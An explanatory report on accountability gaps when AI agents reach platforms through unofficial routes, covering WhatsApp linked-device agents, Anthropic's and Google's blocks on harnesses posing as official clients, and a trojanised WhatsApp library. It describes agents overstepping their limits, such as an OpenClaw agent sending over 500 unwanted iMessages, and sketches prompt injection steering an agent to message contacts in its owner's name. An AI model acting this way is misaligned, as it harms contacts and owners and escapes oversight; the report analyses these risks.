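# AI Agents on Unofficial Interfaces and the Accountability Gaps They Create

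## What official interfaces provide and why agents go around them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a situation, chooses a step, and carries it out with software tools. Many useful steps take place on a *platform*, an online service run by someone else, such as WhatsApp, Amazon or a bank. Many platforms offer an *official interface*, which lets outside software use the platform on stated terms. An *unofficial interface* is any way for software to use a platform without the platform's approval for that kind of use. Agents use both, and people who run an agent for themselves often prefer an unofficial one.

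A *client* is a program that sends requests to a platform's servers, such as the platform's own phone app, a web browser, or an independent copy. After a login, the server issues the client a *session token*, a secret that the client sends with each later request in place of the password. Anyone who holds the token can act as the account. A web client usually also sends a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the browser and its version. The client writes this line itself, so the server cannot tell from the string alone whether it is accurate.

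An *API*, or application programming interface, is a documented set of requests that a server accepts from other programs. Most official interfaces are APIs that require users to register for a key. *Scraping* means extracting data from pages that a platform built for human readers. The *terms of service* are the contract that a user accepts when opening an account, and they often state what software may do on the platform.

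An agent's *operator* is the person or organisation that sets it to work. For a consumer product, this is the user. The *harness* is the software around the language model that runs the agent's loop of reading, deciding and using tools. The *model vendor* is the company that hosts the model and keeps records of the harness's calls to it.

### An official interface: the WhatsApp Business Platform

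Meta, which owns WhatsApp, runs an API for companies that want to message their customers. To send a text, a company's software makes one web request to Meta's server. The request's URL contains an ID for the company's phone number, a header contains an access token, and the body contains the recipient's number and the message text.

The company has to set up several things before that request will work. Meta's *About the WhatsApp Business Platform* lists a business portfolio (the container for everything the company runs on Meta's services), a WhatsApp account that holds its phone numbers, a messaging account for billing and message templates, a registered app, and tokens with suitable permissions. Meta can therefore trace any message from the token to the app, then to the portfolio and the people who administer it.

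Registered businesses must also follow rules on conduct. Under Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy* (version of September 23, 2026), a business must keep an accurate profile with contact details for customer support. It may message only people who gave it their number or username and agreed to hear from it. It can start a conversation only with a template, a message whose wording Meta has approved beforehand. For 24 hours after the customer's most recent message, the business may reply without a template. Software may write these replies, but the customer must have a prompt and clear way to get further help, such as a transfer to a human agent, a phone number or a support form.

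Meta also limits how many people a business can message. According to Meta's *Messaging Limits*, a new portfolio may message 250 different people in any 24 hours, not counting those with an open reply window. The limit can rise to 2,000 if the business verifies its identity or builds a record of well-received messages, and then in steps to 10,000, 100,000 and no limit. All the phone numbers in a portfolio share one allowance, so adding numbers does not raise it. Under a separate rate limit, each number can send the same person one message every six seconds, with some room for bursts.

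Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform policy and spam enforcement* describes a warning first, then blocks of one or three days on sending templates, then blocks of five, seven or thirty days on sending anything. After these come an indefinite lock, which only an appeal can lift, and permanent removal. For scams, child exploitation and other severe harms, Meta removes the business immediately. It emails each notice to the administrators that the business has named, and an appeal typically takes one or two days. A business can therefore lose its official access permanently, although Nous Research, which makes an agent called Hermes, tells users that the official route carries no risk of a ban. The business does receive notice and a reason, and it can usually appeal.

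The arrangement is loose in two respects. First, a company can register without proving its identity and still message 250 strangers a day if it says they opted in. Second, the official interface does not identify the agent. Meta puts a free-form reply typed by an employee and one composed by another company's AI in the same billing category, "service". The record traces each message to a business that is responsible for it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

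### The same message from a personal account

A dental clinic could use the WhatsApp Business Platform to tell a patient that an appointment has moved to three o'clock. The receptionist could instead connect an agent to a personal WhatsApp account and have it send the patient the same message.

The terms for personal accounts rule out the second arrangement. WhatsApp (2021) forbids automatic messaging and any non-personal use that it has not authorised. It also forbids reverse engineering the service, or creating software that works substantially like it and offering that software to others without authorisation.

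| | Clinic's account on the Business Platform | Agent on the receptionist's personal account |
|---|---|---|
| Who is registered | The clinic, with an app, contact details and named administrators | The receptionist, by phone number; neither the clinic nor the agent |
| Who sets the limits | Meta, in published tiers that depend on verification and message quality | The terms allow no automatic messages; in practice the operator sets the pace until WhatsApp steps in |
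| Whom WhatsApp can cut off | The clinic, in steps from a warning to permanent removal | The receptionist, who loses private chats as well; the agent's software still works with another account |

The last row matters most for accountability. A ban on the clinic's business account penalises the organisation that chose to send the message, whereas a ban on the personal account penalises the owner of the phone number, who may have had little say in what the agent wrote. Meta reserves the right to withdraw a company's official access if the company also uses WhatsApp in unauthorised ways, but it must first discover that the clinic was behind the receptionist's account.

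### Why agents take the unofficial route

The most obvious reason agents go around the official interface is that it serves businesses, while most personal agents work for individuals. Nous Research's *WhatsApp Setup* states that WhatsApp does not officially support third-party bots outside the business API. A separate business number doesn't help a person who wants help with an existing account, with its friends, family groups and years of conversation. The unofficial route, by contrast, requires no Meta developer account or business verification.

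The 24-hour window is another obstacle. If an assistant has to remind its user of a flight next Thursday, the window may have closed by then, and the assistant will need an approved template. Early builds of OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, reached WhatsApp through the business service of Twilio, a company that sells access to messaging networks. The project, then named Clawdbot, dropped that support, citing in its January 2026 documentation the reply window, frequent blocks on "chatty" use, and the poor fit of business numbers for a personal assistant. It is unclear how much the window matters by itself. Nous Research's *WhatsApp Business Cloud API Setup* estimates that ordinary back-and-forth, which the window permits indefinitely, covers more than 95 per cent of normal bot use. It also reports that most people who run Hermes for personal projects prefer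 the unofficial connection, while most who run bots for customers prefer the official one. It gives no figures for these preferences, but the split is what one would expect if the type of account were the main obstacle.

WhatsApp began to change this a little in September 2026, when it started a small test that lets a user connect up to five outside agents to an account, each with its own key (WABetaInfo, *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents*, 2026). An agent can read only what the user writes in its own chat. It cannot see contacts, and users cannot add it to groups. The test lets people talk to an agent inside WhatsApp, but there is still no official way for an agent to read a family group and answer on its owner's behalf.

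Price is a weaker reason to avoid the official interface than it seems, at least for individuals. Meta made replies inside the 24-hour window free for businesses in November 2024 and later announced that this would end on October 1, 2026. Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* now lists 1,000 free replies a month for each business number and a charge for the rest, including those written by another company's AI. Someone who gets thirty replies a day from an assistant would stay under the allowance. A business that sends 10,000 replies a month in Brazil, where Meta's example rate is 0.68 US cents, would pay about $61 for delivery. Meta estimates that running a capable third-party model costs around nine cents a reply, or about $900 for the same traffic, so delivery is a small part of the bill. Companies that send marketing messages in bulk would save more by avoiding the official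 interface, because they pay for every template message there. DM Champ, which sells messaging software, lists having no per-message fee as a feature of the unofficial route.

Sometimes the platform competes with the agent. Meta sells businesses its own AI agent for WhatsApp, which it estimates costs about half as much per reply as a capable outside model. The News International reported in *WhatsApp beta to let you add up to 5 AI agents* (2026) that Meta had also closed the API to rival assistants until the EU forced it to reopen access. A developer shut out this way can give up the platform's users or find another route to them.

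A broader motive is the wish for people to be able to choose their own tools. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. An agent that works across many services could compare prices, manage subscriptions, challenge unfair charges, and make it easier to leave a platform whose defaults favour the platform over the user. The paper's central principle, delegation, is that a person entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, since the agent only exercises an entitlement the person already has. But the extent of that entitlement is disputed. WhatsApp grants its users a licence for personal use without automatic messaging, and would say there is nothing further to delegate.

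Platforms have reasons for caution besides self-interest. As Pattison and colleagues recount, websites before 2024 relied largely on robots.txt, a file in which a site asks crawlers to avoid certain pages, and on signs of automation such as the user-agent string and the speed of requests. Some early AI crawlers ignored the file and disguised those signs. Site owners reported steep rises in traffic and began to treat all automated visitors as hostile, including agents that real customers had sent. Developers responded with better disguises, and each side can now fairly cite the other's conduct to justify its own.

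### Unapproved, illegal and harmful access

Arguments about unofficial interfaces often conflate three questions: whether the platform permits the access, whether the law permits it, and whether it harms anyone. WhatsApp's terms, for example, have one clause for illegal conduct and a separate section on harm to WhatsApp and its users, but they put automatic messaging under "illegal or impermissible communications", so a reader can't tell which of the two it is.

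Suppose an agent texts its owner's husband from her WhatsApp account to say that her train is late. This breaches WhatsApp's terms, and WhatsApp could suspend her account for it, even though the message doesn't harm her husband and may help him. The terms are a contract between the user and the platform. The platform can sue over a breach, but a breach does not by itself make the user a criminal.

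Illegality here means breaking a rule that binds people regardless of what they have signed. In the United States the main one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Pattison and colleagues write that a platform can invoke it when somebody gets round a technical barrier the platform has put up, though courts are still working out what this means for an agent that has its user's permission. An operator could face a claim even if its agent only read one page behind the barrier and changed nothing. Other rules depend on damage. For example, trespass to chattels, a common-law claim for interference with someone's property, generally requires the platform to show that the automated traffic impaired its servers or would do so.

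An agent with every approval can also cause harm. If the clinic's agent sends a patient the wrong time through the Business Platform, the patient misses the appointment, even though nobody has broken an access rule. Fraudsters also register as businesses, so Meta has a procedure for removing them immediately.

An agent's use of an unofficial route is therefore poor evidence that it did damage. The route matters much more for what happens after something goes wrong. When the clinic's official messages go wrong, Meta can restrict an account and write to an administrator, and the patient has a number to call. With an unofficial route, there may be only the name of an account holder.

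### Four routes and one question

Agents reach platforms without approval in four main ways. An agent can join a messaging account as a *linked device*, an extra client that the account owner authorizes, much like pairing a computer with a phone. OpenClaw's WhatsApp setup page describes this kind of connection. An agent can also use a copied client or a borrowed session token, so that the server identifies it as approved software. It can operate a web page or phone screen as a person would, by reading, clicking and typing. Finally, it can scrape data from pages without using the API.

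Suppose an agent on a linked device misreads an instruction and sends a false request for money to a hundred of its owner's contacts while the owner, who is also its operator, is asleep. The contacts see a message from a friend. WhatsApp can see that the account is sending messages and can suspend it, but cannot read personal chats because they are end-to-end encrypted. The model vendor may have a record of the text its model produced, but not of which account sent it or to whom.

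This is an *accountability gap*, in which a harmful act is visible but nobody can readily tie it to a party who must answer for it. The gap may be narrow, as when the owner wakes up and admits to running the agent, or wide, as when the account belongs to somebody who has never heard of the operator. Its width depends on the route, the records each party keeps, and the law. When an agent does damage through an unofficial interface, who can see it, who can stop it, and who has to answer for it?

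## Agents as linked devices on messaging accounts

An agent joins a WhatsApp account as a linked device, the same way a person's laptop does. It can then read the owner's chats and send messages in them under the owner's name.

The developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, which connects this way, in November 2025. Its first name was WhatsApp Relay, according to the article *Agents Unleashed*. It later became Clawdbot. It was renamed Moltbot on January 27, 2026, and OpenClaw on January 30 (Willison, 2026). OpenClaw reaches WhatsApp through Baileys, an open-source library that, like OpenClaw, does not come from WhatsApp. Baileys exchanges data with WhatsApp's servers in the same format as WhatsApp Web, the browser version of the service.

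### How an agent joins the account

The operator starts a login on the computer where OpenClaw will run, and a QR code appears on the screen. The account's owner, usually the same person, scans it from the linked-devices menu in WhatsApp on their phone. If the owner has turned on biometric authentication, such as a fingerprint check, they must complete it before scanning. WhatsApp also lets the owner type a one-time code instead of scanning.

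The new device then has its own *identity key*, a long-lived cryptographic key that represents only that device. As Meta (2021) explains, WhatsApp previously gave each user a single identity key, held on the phone, and a computer only mirrored what the phone had decrypted. Now WhatsApp's server keeps a list of each account's devices, and each device connects to the server independently. An agent on a linked device can therefore keep answering messages when the phone's battery is dead, but WhatsApp logs out every linked device if the phone stays inactive for a long period.

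Linking a device also copies data to it. The phone encrypts a bundle of messages from recent chats and sends it to the new device, followed by contact names and other settings. The agent's computer can therefore receive messages that people wrote before the agent existed. OpenClaw stores the connection's credentials in a file on that computer, so the operator has to protect the file like a password.

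### From an incoming message to a reply

Suppose the owner has a phone and a linked agent, and a friend has a phone and a laptop. When the friend writes from the phone, WhatsApp encrypts the message three times, once each for the owner's phone, the agent and the friend's own laptop. Only the device that holds the matching keys can decrypt each copy. (Groups use a more economical scheme, in which a sender shares a key with every device in the group and then encrypts each message once.)

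The agent's copy arrives at the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the operator's computer and keeps the connection to WhatsApp open. The United Nations University describes the gateway as sitting between the messaging apps, the agent's tools and an external model. Baileys decrypts the message at the gateway. OpenClaw then checks the sender against the operator's rules and, if they allow the message, sends its text to a language model. The model writes a reply, and Baileys encrypts it for the friend's two devices and the owner's phone. The friend sees the reply in the existing chat as a message from the owner.

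End-to-end encryption still works as intended, since it protects messages between devices and the agent's computer is one of those devices. The gateway then sends the decrypted text to the model vendor. An operator can avoid this by running a model on their own hardware, though OpenClaw warns in its security guide that smaller models are generally easier to manipulate.

An agent can become active without a new message. By default, OpenClaw wakes every 30 minutes, reads a checklist and determines whether anything needs doing. After an interruption, it can also answer messages up to 20 minutes old that arrived while it was offline.

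### What each party sees

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | All chats, including the agent's replies, and a list of linked devices with the time each was last used | Why the agent wrote a reply, unless OpenClaw's stored transcripts make it clear |
| Contact | Replies under the owner's name, read receipts and typing notices | Whether the owner or the agent read the message and wrote the reply |
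| WhatsApp | Which accounts are in contact and which devices each account has | The text of the messages |
| Model vendor | The text that OpenClaw puts in its prompt, with any names or numbers in it, and the model's output | Whether WhatsApp delivered the reply |

The contact is in the weakest position. OpenClaw sends read receipts by default for messages it accepts, and the contact can see a typing notice while the model is working. People ordinarily take these as signs that their friend is holding the phone. OpenClaw can prefix its replies with the agent's name, which contacts talking to the agent would need most, but its WhatsApp guide describes the automatic prefix as a safeguard for the owner's chat with their own number.

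Contacts are unlikely to notice the new device either. WhatsApp gives each pair of users a security code that they can compare to confirm whose devices they are writing to, and since 2021 the code has covered all the devices on an account. But Meta also made devices establish trust among themselves automatically, so a contact needs to compare codes again only if the owner re-registers the whole account, not when the owner links a new laptop or an agent. A contact who did compare codes could confirm the devices' keys, but not whether a person or a program was using the devices.

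### Contacts who never agreed to an agent

Anyone who messages a friend on WhatsApp already relies on that friend's discretion, because encryption doesn't stop the friend from showing the message to others, forwarding it or taking a screenshot. Using an agent is arguably just another thing a recipient may do with a message. This argument has some merit, and a person who asks a model for help with one difficult reply is doing nothing very new.

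With a standing agent, nobody decides whether to forward each individual message. The gateway forwards every message that meets a rule, including those the owner has not yet read and might have preferred to keep private. The messages then go to a company that the contact did not choose. WhatsApp does not keep a message on its servers after delivery, but OpenClaw saves transcripts on the operator's disk, where any program with access to the files can read them.

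The agent may also carry information between contacts. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, all direct messages go into one continuous session by default, so that the assistant keeps its memory across apps. If a sister and a colleague can both message the agent, the model may have the sister's messages in its context when it answers the colleague. OpenClaw recommends separate sessions for this case, but the operator has to turn them on.

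In group chats, the agent also affects people who have never addressed it. OpenClaw normally waits until somebody mentions the agent, then gives the model up to 50 earlier messages as context. By default, these can include messages from people the operator has not permitted to use the agent. A setting filters them out, and OpenClaw treats complaints about the default as suggestions for hardening unless somebody shows that a security boundary failed. This makes sense if the permission list is meant to protect the operator from strangers' commands, but it doesn't help group members who don't want their messages sent to a model vendor. WhatsApp's own test of third-party agents avoids the problem by confining the agent to a separate chat with the user.

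### Controls on incoming and outgoing messages

OpenClaw has fairly strict defaults for who can trigger the agent. Its main check on direct messages is *pairing*, which is separate from linking a device. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, an unknown sender automatically receives an eight-character code, and the model does not get the message unless the operator approves the sender. Requests expire after an hour, and at most three can be pending at once. The operator can instead use an *allowlist*, a list of permitted senders that silently blocks everyone else, or accept messages from everyone or no one. Groups also have a sender list, in addition to the rule about mentions.

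Pairing suits an agent with its own phone number. On a personal number, the "unknown senders" are the owner's friends and relatives, and the check sends them odd messages. In *My OpenClaw Randomly Messaged My Girlfriend*, Gu (2026) describes moving an agent from WhatsApp to Discord and believing that the WhatsApp connection was gone. But the account details were still in OpenClaw's settings, and the agent was still on WhatsApp's list of linked devices. While Gu slept, his girlfriend's messages triggered pairing requests, and she received several automated replies. The model never conversed with her, so pairing worked as designed. OpenClaw's setup for personal numbers now creates an allowlist containing the owner's number, so that the owner can instruct the agent in a chat with themselves while others get no reply.

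Fewer restrictions apply to what the agent sends. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* assures users that the agent will not message their contacts, because it only replies to chats it receives or sends messages that the user explicitly triggers. OpenClaw's *Security*, however, states that an agent with access to the messaging tool can send to other conversations, and through other messaging services, unless the operator restricts it. The two descriptions are consistent only if the model correctly understands what the user has triggered. For example, if a user asks it to "let everyone know I'm running late", the model has to decide whom to message.

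A third party can also try to steer the agent through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text the model will read, such as a message, an email or a web page, in the hope that the model will follow them. A permission list blocks messages from strangers, but not a hostile web page that the owner asks the agent to summarise. The danger is greater when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with outsiders, and agents on messaging accounts commonly do all three. If several people may message the agent, each can steer it to do anything it has permission to do. A friend on the permission list could therefore make the agent send something in the owner's name, and the recipient would have no reason to suspect the friend.

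For these reasons OpenClaw advises against giving an agent full autonomy over personal messages. It recommends using a separate number or account and having the user approve the agent's drafts before they are sent. These are good precautions, but they are only advice. A separate number makes the agent easier to disconnect, and contacts can at least see that a message didn't come from their friend's usual account. But it also gives up access to the owner's existing conversations, which is the main attraction of a linked device.

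The operator alone decides whether these controls apply. Operators can change OpenClaw's defaults and, according to its security guide, can disable even the hard controls "by design". Since the code is open, they can also rewrite it. WhatsApp doesn't restrict the connection to part of the account either. If an operator permits the agent to use only one group, messages from the other groups still reach the operator's computer, where OpenClaw discards them.

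Logging out the linked device from WhatsApp on the phone is the one control the owner has that does not depend on OpenClaw. It cuts the agent off even if the agent's computer is out of reach. However, it can't limit the agent's access without ending it entirely, and it helps only once the owner has noticed a problem.

### The 500 iMessages

In early February 2026, the software engineer Chris Boyd told Bloomberg that OpenClaw had sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and had spammed random contacts. He had used the agent for a daily news digest without trouble before giving it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The full report is in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026).

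OpenClaw connects to iMessage differently than it does to WhatsApp. OpenClaw's *iMessage*, a guide from a few months after the incident, describes a helper program on a Mac that is signed in to Apple's Messages app. The helper reads the Mac's message database and sends messages through the app, so it uses neither Baileys nor a new linked device. As with WhatsApp, recipients get messages from the owner's account.

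The report doesn't give a technical cause or describe how Boyd had configured the agent, so any account of which control failed is an inference. Pairing was already the default for iMessage that week, but the limits OpenClaw now documents make it unlikely that the agent was just sending hundreds of pairing codes. At about one code an hour for each sender, 500 codes to two people would take more than ten days, and Boyd had only begun experimenting with OpenClaw at the end of January. A loop in which the agent kept responding to its own messages would fit the numbers better, but nobody has shown that this happened.

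An access check may also have failed. GitLab lists a flaw in an OpenClaw plugin for BlueBubbles, another way of connecting to iMessage. When an operator chose pairing or an allowlist but left the list of senders empty, the plugin treated senders as authorised, so an operator could select the right setting and still not be protected. No published evidence connects the flaw to Boyd's messages.

No effective control on outgoing messages stopped the flood, whatever started it. An approval step would have prevented it, because Boyd would have had to accept each message. An hourly cap would have contained it, but only if the cap were low enough. Even Meta's official interface, which limits messages to the same person to one every six seconds, would permit 500 in fifty minutes. The checks on who may contact an agent are of little use when the agent itself sends too many messages.

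Boyd called OpenClaw "half-baked" and said it had come out too early. Steinberger replied that the software was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks, and that the main security breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines. That reply is not very convincing in this case. Boyd is a software engineer who later wrote his own security patches for OpenClaw, so he is close to the kind of user Steinberger had in mind, and the contacts who received the spam had no guidelines to read. Who had set the agent to work was at least easy to establish, since Boyd operated it, owned the account and reported the problem himself.

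### Tampered copies of the library

An operator who configures OpenClaw carefully still has to trust Baileys, the library that makes the connection. Baileys has to handle the account's credentials and every decrypted message, so a malicious copy could steal them without further permission.

Researchers at Koi Security found such a copy, named lotusbail, in late 2025 on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Its author had started from the genuine Baileys code and kept it working, so a developer who tested the package would have seen it send and receive WhatsApp messages as promised. It had been on npm for six months and had more than 56,000 downloads. Koi did not report how many accounts the package compromised, and the download figure is a poor guide because automated systems often download the same package many times.

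Lotusbail placed an extra layer of code around the connection to WhatsApp. The layer copied the login credentials, contact list, media files and all messages sent and received, then encrypted the copies and sent them to the attacker's server. The author hid the server's address by encoding it several times, and added 27 traps that froze the program if someone tried to examine it with debugging tools.

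The package also contained a fixed pairing code, encrypted to hide it, that linked the attacker's device to the account when the developer logged in. The attacker could then read the owner's chats and send messages as the owner. Removing the package did not end this access, because the attacker's device was still linked on WhatsApp's server. The owner had to unlink it in WhatsApp.

SecurityWeek's *NPM Package With 56,000 Downloads Steals WhatsApp Credentials, Data* and ThaiCERT's *Malicious NPM Package “Lotusbail” Steals Data and Takes Over WhatsApp Accounts* (2025), a December 29 warning from Thailand's computer emergency team, both appear to repeat Koi's findings. The technical details therefore rest on the analysis of one company, which sells a product for detecting such packages. Koi did not connect lotusbail to OpenClaw, which uses Baileys itself.

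OpenClaw advises users to prefer add-ons from trusted authors and pinned versions, meaning exact releases that do not change without the user's knowledge. Pinning lowers the risk of a bad update, but it would not have helped a developer who had already chosen lotusbail. Koi argues that automated reviews tend to approve code that works and has many downloads.

A hijacked link also makes it harder to establish who wrote a message. A fraudulent request for money comes from the owner's account whether the owner's agent misread an instruction or a thief used a second linked device. The owner may blame the agent and uninstall it while the thief's device remains connected.

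## Copied clients and borrowed subscription tokens

A linked device has its own key and its own entry in WhatsApp's list of linked devices, so the account's owner can see it. A program that borrows a session token may not add an entry. If the program also identifies itself as the official client that logged in, the server's records attribute its activity to that client.

AI companies have faced this problem on their own platforms. Before January 2026, people ran third-party harnesses on flat-rate subscriptions to Claude, Anthropic's language model. The harnesses identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, the company's own coding agent.

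### What goes missing with the official client

The server can check that a token is valid, but the client supplies its own name. If a copied client gives the official client's name, the server will treat it as the official client unless the platform ties the token to one device or has the device prove which program it is running.

The name matters because a company knows how its own client behaves. It can write the client to pace its requests and to send *telemetry*, automatic reports about errors, software versions and the features in use. A copied client does only what its author programmed it to do, so its requests may come faster or in odd patterns, and it usually sends no telemetry.

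Suppose an outside harness has a bug that makes it resend a long request whenever a reply is cut off. Anthropic's server records a burst of traffic that appears to come from Claude Code. If it did, error reports would arrive with the burst, and engineers could trace the fault to a particular version. Instead, they have no reports and are looking for a fault that isn't in their program. The burst also distorts the company's figures for how much a typical Claude Code user consumes, which it needs to set rate limits. An unfamiliar client under its own name would cause less confusion, since nobody would expect error reports from it.

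### From the January block to the May credit

Claude's individual plans cost $20 a month for Pro and $100 or $200 for Max, with five-hour and weekly usage limits. Developers who use the API instead pay for the amount of text the model reads and writes. A programmer quoted by VentureBeat in January 2026 estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a critical blog post by a developer who uses Claude Code daily, puts the figure at $1,000 to $5,800 for a $200 subscriber who runs agents in loops through an outside tool. Both are users' estimates based on list prices, not Anthropic's computing costs.

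On January 9, 2026, Anthropic began rejecting subscription logins from outside harnesses. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and Clawdbot, later renamed OpenClaw, stopped connecting. PiunikaWeb (2026) found no public announcement that day. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, then explained that Anthropic had tightened safeguards against tools that posed as Claude Code. The change also set off abuse filters that automatically banned some users. Shihipar acknowledged the error, and by January 10 Anthropic had lifted every such ban it knew of.

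Anthropic stated the rule more plainly in February. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) describes terms that restricted subscription logins to Claude's own apps and Claude Code. (OAuth is a common way to give a program access to an account without giving it the password.) After an outcry, Anthropic said that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex. Anthropic's *Agent SDK*, a documentation page from October 2025, already barred outside developers from using Claude.ai's rate limits in their products without approval. Critics therefore overstated their case when they accused Anthropic of enforcing a rule in January that it published only in February. But the earlier restriction was addressed to developers, and ordinary subscribers had little reason to read it.

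In March, Anthropic sent legal demands to OpenCode, whose maintainers removed the subscription login and the rest of their Anthropic code. OpenClaw was evidently still running on subscriptions, because Anthropic had to cut it off in April. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, announced the change on Friday, April 3 (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026), and it took effect at noon Pacific time the next day. In *Tell HN*, the user firloop posted the email sent to subscribers. They could keep using OpenClaw with their Claude login, but only through "extra usage", which Anthropic bills separately. The same policy would soon cover all outside harnesses. Anthropic offered refunds and a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription.

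Users soon had another way to run OpenClaw on a subscription plan. Random Chaos' *Anthropic Reinstates Sanction for OpenClaw-Style Claude CLI Reuse* relays a statement in OpenClaw's documentation that Anthropic staff had again allowed OpenClaw to work through Claude Code. OpenClaw hands the task to the genuine Claude Code program on the user's computer, which then contacts Anthropic.

On May 13, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside agents, to start on June 15. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* called this a major reversal with a big catch. The credit would equal the subscription price, $20 to $200, and agents would use it up at full API rates. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, told its users that Claude Code would draw on the plan's ordinary limits when run in a terminal, but on the credit when run inside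 Zed's editor.

### Where the policy stands

The May plan never took effect because Anthropic paused it on June 15, the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* still carries the pause notice, which says the Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents), Claude Code's command for unattended runs, and third-party apps continue to draw on subscription limits.

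The notice is hard to square with what some users saw. In July, a developer who connected the Pi coding agent directly to a Claude account got a warning that outside harnesses were billed as extra usage, as told in Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). Probably the June notice covers apps that call Claude through Anthropic's own software, and the warning covers harnesses that use the login by themselves. Anthropic's current rules fit that reading:

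| How an agent uses Claude | Anthropic's rule | What pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| With an API key | Preferred for outside tools | Metered charges, after any monthly API credit |
| Through the user's own unmodified copy of Claude Code | Allowed for ordinary individual use | The plan's limits |
| Through a harness that uses the Claude login under its own name | At Anthropic's discretion | Usage credits bought separately, if Anthropic so decides |
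| Through a harness that poses as Claude Code | Prohibited | Nothing, and Anthropic may act against the user |

The discretion in the third row comes from Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account*. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* is stricter and forbids outside developers from routing requests through their users' plan credentials, or collecting or storing session tokens. The two pages are compatible only if Anthropic makes exceptions to the stricter rule, and subscribers can't easily tell which tools have an exception.

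In October 2026, Anthropic added a monthly API credit of $100 or $200 for Max subscribers (the $200 tier has since been renamed Ultra). Under Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, Pro subscribers don't get the credit, and it is separate from the plan's limits. The credit resembles the one announced in May but adds to the existing allowance instead of replacing part of it. *Anthropic*, the OpenClaw agent's guide to using Claude, now lists an API key and an installed copy of Claude Code as the two main options, and warns that Anthropic can change the billing at any time.

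### Telemetry, price or lock-in

Anthropic's explanation changed between January and April. Shihipar first said that harnesses posing as Claude Code produced unusual traffic without telemetry, which made it harder to debug problems, manage rate limits and help users, who often blamed the model when a harness failed. In its April email, Anthropic instead cited capacity, saying that outside tools put "an outsized strain" on its systems.

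Critics thought Anthropic wanted to charge more and to keep developers inside Claude Code. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile". When OpenClaw lost access in April, its creator said the timing was no coincidence, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents*.

The telemetry argument is a good reason to prohibit disguise, but it does not explain the April change. Outside harnesses that use an API key send Anthropic no Claude Code telemetry either, and Anthropic has accepted them throughout. From April it also accepted OpenClaw on a Claude login if the user paid extra, although the extra payment does not restore the missing telemetry.

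Capacity explains more, because a company can set plan limits higher than most customers will reach and sell more usage than it could supply if everyone reached them. Some subscribers objected that the limits are fixed whatever client a person uses, but an agent can work all night and use far more of its allowance than a person would. One commenter on firloop's post estimated, without giving a source, that an OpenClaw user consumes six to eight times as much as a human subscriber. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* compares dozens or hundreds of prompts a day from a person with thousands of requests from a coding agent, at a company already short of computing power.

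However, Claude Code can also run all night. Anthropic shipped a plugin for the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which feeds an agent's failures back to it until the code passes its tests, and Claude Code can also run tasks on a schedule. The programmer's $1,000 estimate was for Claude Code, not for an outside tool. If strain were the whole reason, Anthropic would have to limit heavy automation wherever it occurs. The May plan would have partly done this by metering Claude Code's own unattended command along with outside tools, but Anthropic shelved it.

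The suspicion of lock-in therefore has some basis. A person who prefers OpenCode's interface has to pay API prices, while a person who uses Claude Code just as heavily gets the subscription discount. But Anthropic never closed the API to outside harnesses, and it lets OpenClaw use a plan through Claude Code. Because that concession keeps Anthropic's own client in the chain, it is equally consistent with an interest in telemetry and an interest in lock-in. The measures since April look mostly like pricing, though lock-in is at least one of their effects, intended or not. Neither the April email nor the help pages give Anthropic's figures on how much outside harnesses consumed, which would help settle how serious the strain was.

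### Google's restrictions and OpenAI's welcome

In mid-February 2026, Google also locked out some subscribers to its AI Ultra plan without warning after they connected OpenClaw to their accounts through the login for Antigravity, its coding tool. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports losing access only to Antigravity, and another reports getting access back after two weeks. Google's terms for Antigravity prohibit access through third-party software and give OpenClaw as the example.

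Some users in the thread argued that Google's server had accepted the login, and that a server should reject programs that aren't allowed to use it. This is a fair complaint about the warning they received but a weak argument that they had permission, because a server can't reliably reject a program it can't identify. Another user compared the practice to reading Gmail in an independent email program. Google has approved such email programs but had not approved this use, which weakens the comparison. Google later announced an automated, system-wide restoration of the affected accounts but kept the rule.

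OpenAI instead opened its subscriptions to outside tools. Within days of Anthropic's January block, it was working with OpenCode to let ChatGPT subscribers use their plans there through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It made similar arrangements with OpenHands and RooCode. In May, as Anthropic announced its separate credit, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex. OpenClaw still lists Codex subscriptions among its options.

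This was good for business, since Anthropic had just annoyed the developers OpenAI wanted. But OpenAI faces the same costs, and Axios expects every provider to move away from unlimited use eventually. Still, permission helps accountability in practice. The makers of a banned tool that is still in use have a reason to hide it. Permission removes that reason by letting the tool connect under its own name, so a provider that sees strange traffic can ask the tool's makers about it.

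### A known account and an unknown program

These companies could all easily identify who was paying. Anthropic and Google had each subscriber's account and could charge, warn or suspend the subscriber. They also have more information than most platforms, because their records of model use include the text of each request.

A subscriber's account might send two thousand requests between midnight and six, with a valid token and labelled as coming from Claude Code. The subscriber may have started a long coding job before going to bed, OpenClaw may have started a scheduled half-hourly run and got stuck in a loop, or someone may have stolen the token. The text of the requests might offer clues, but the login details would be the same in each case.

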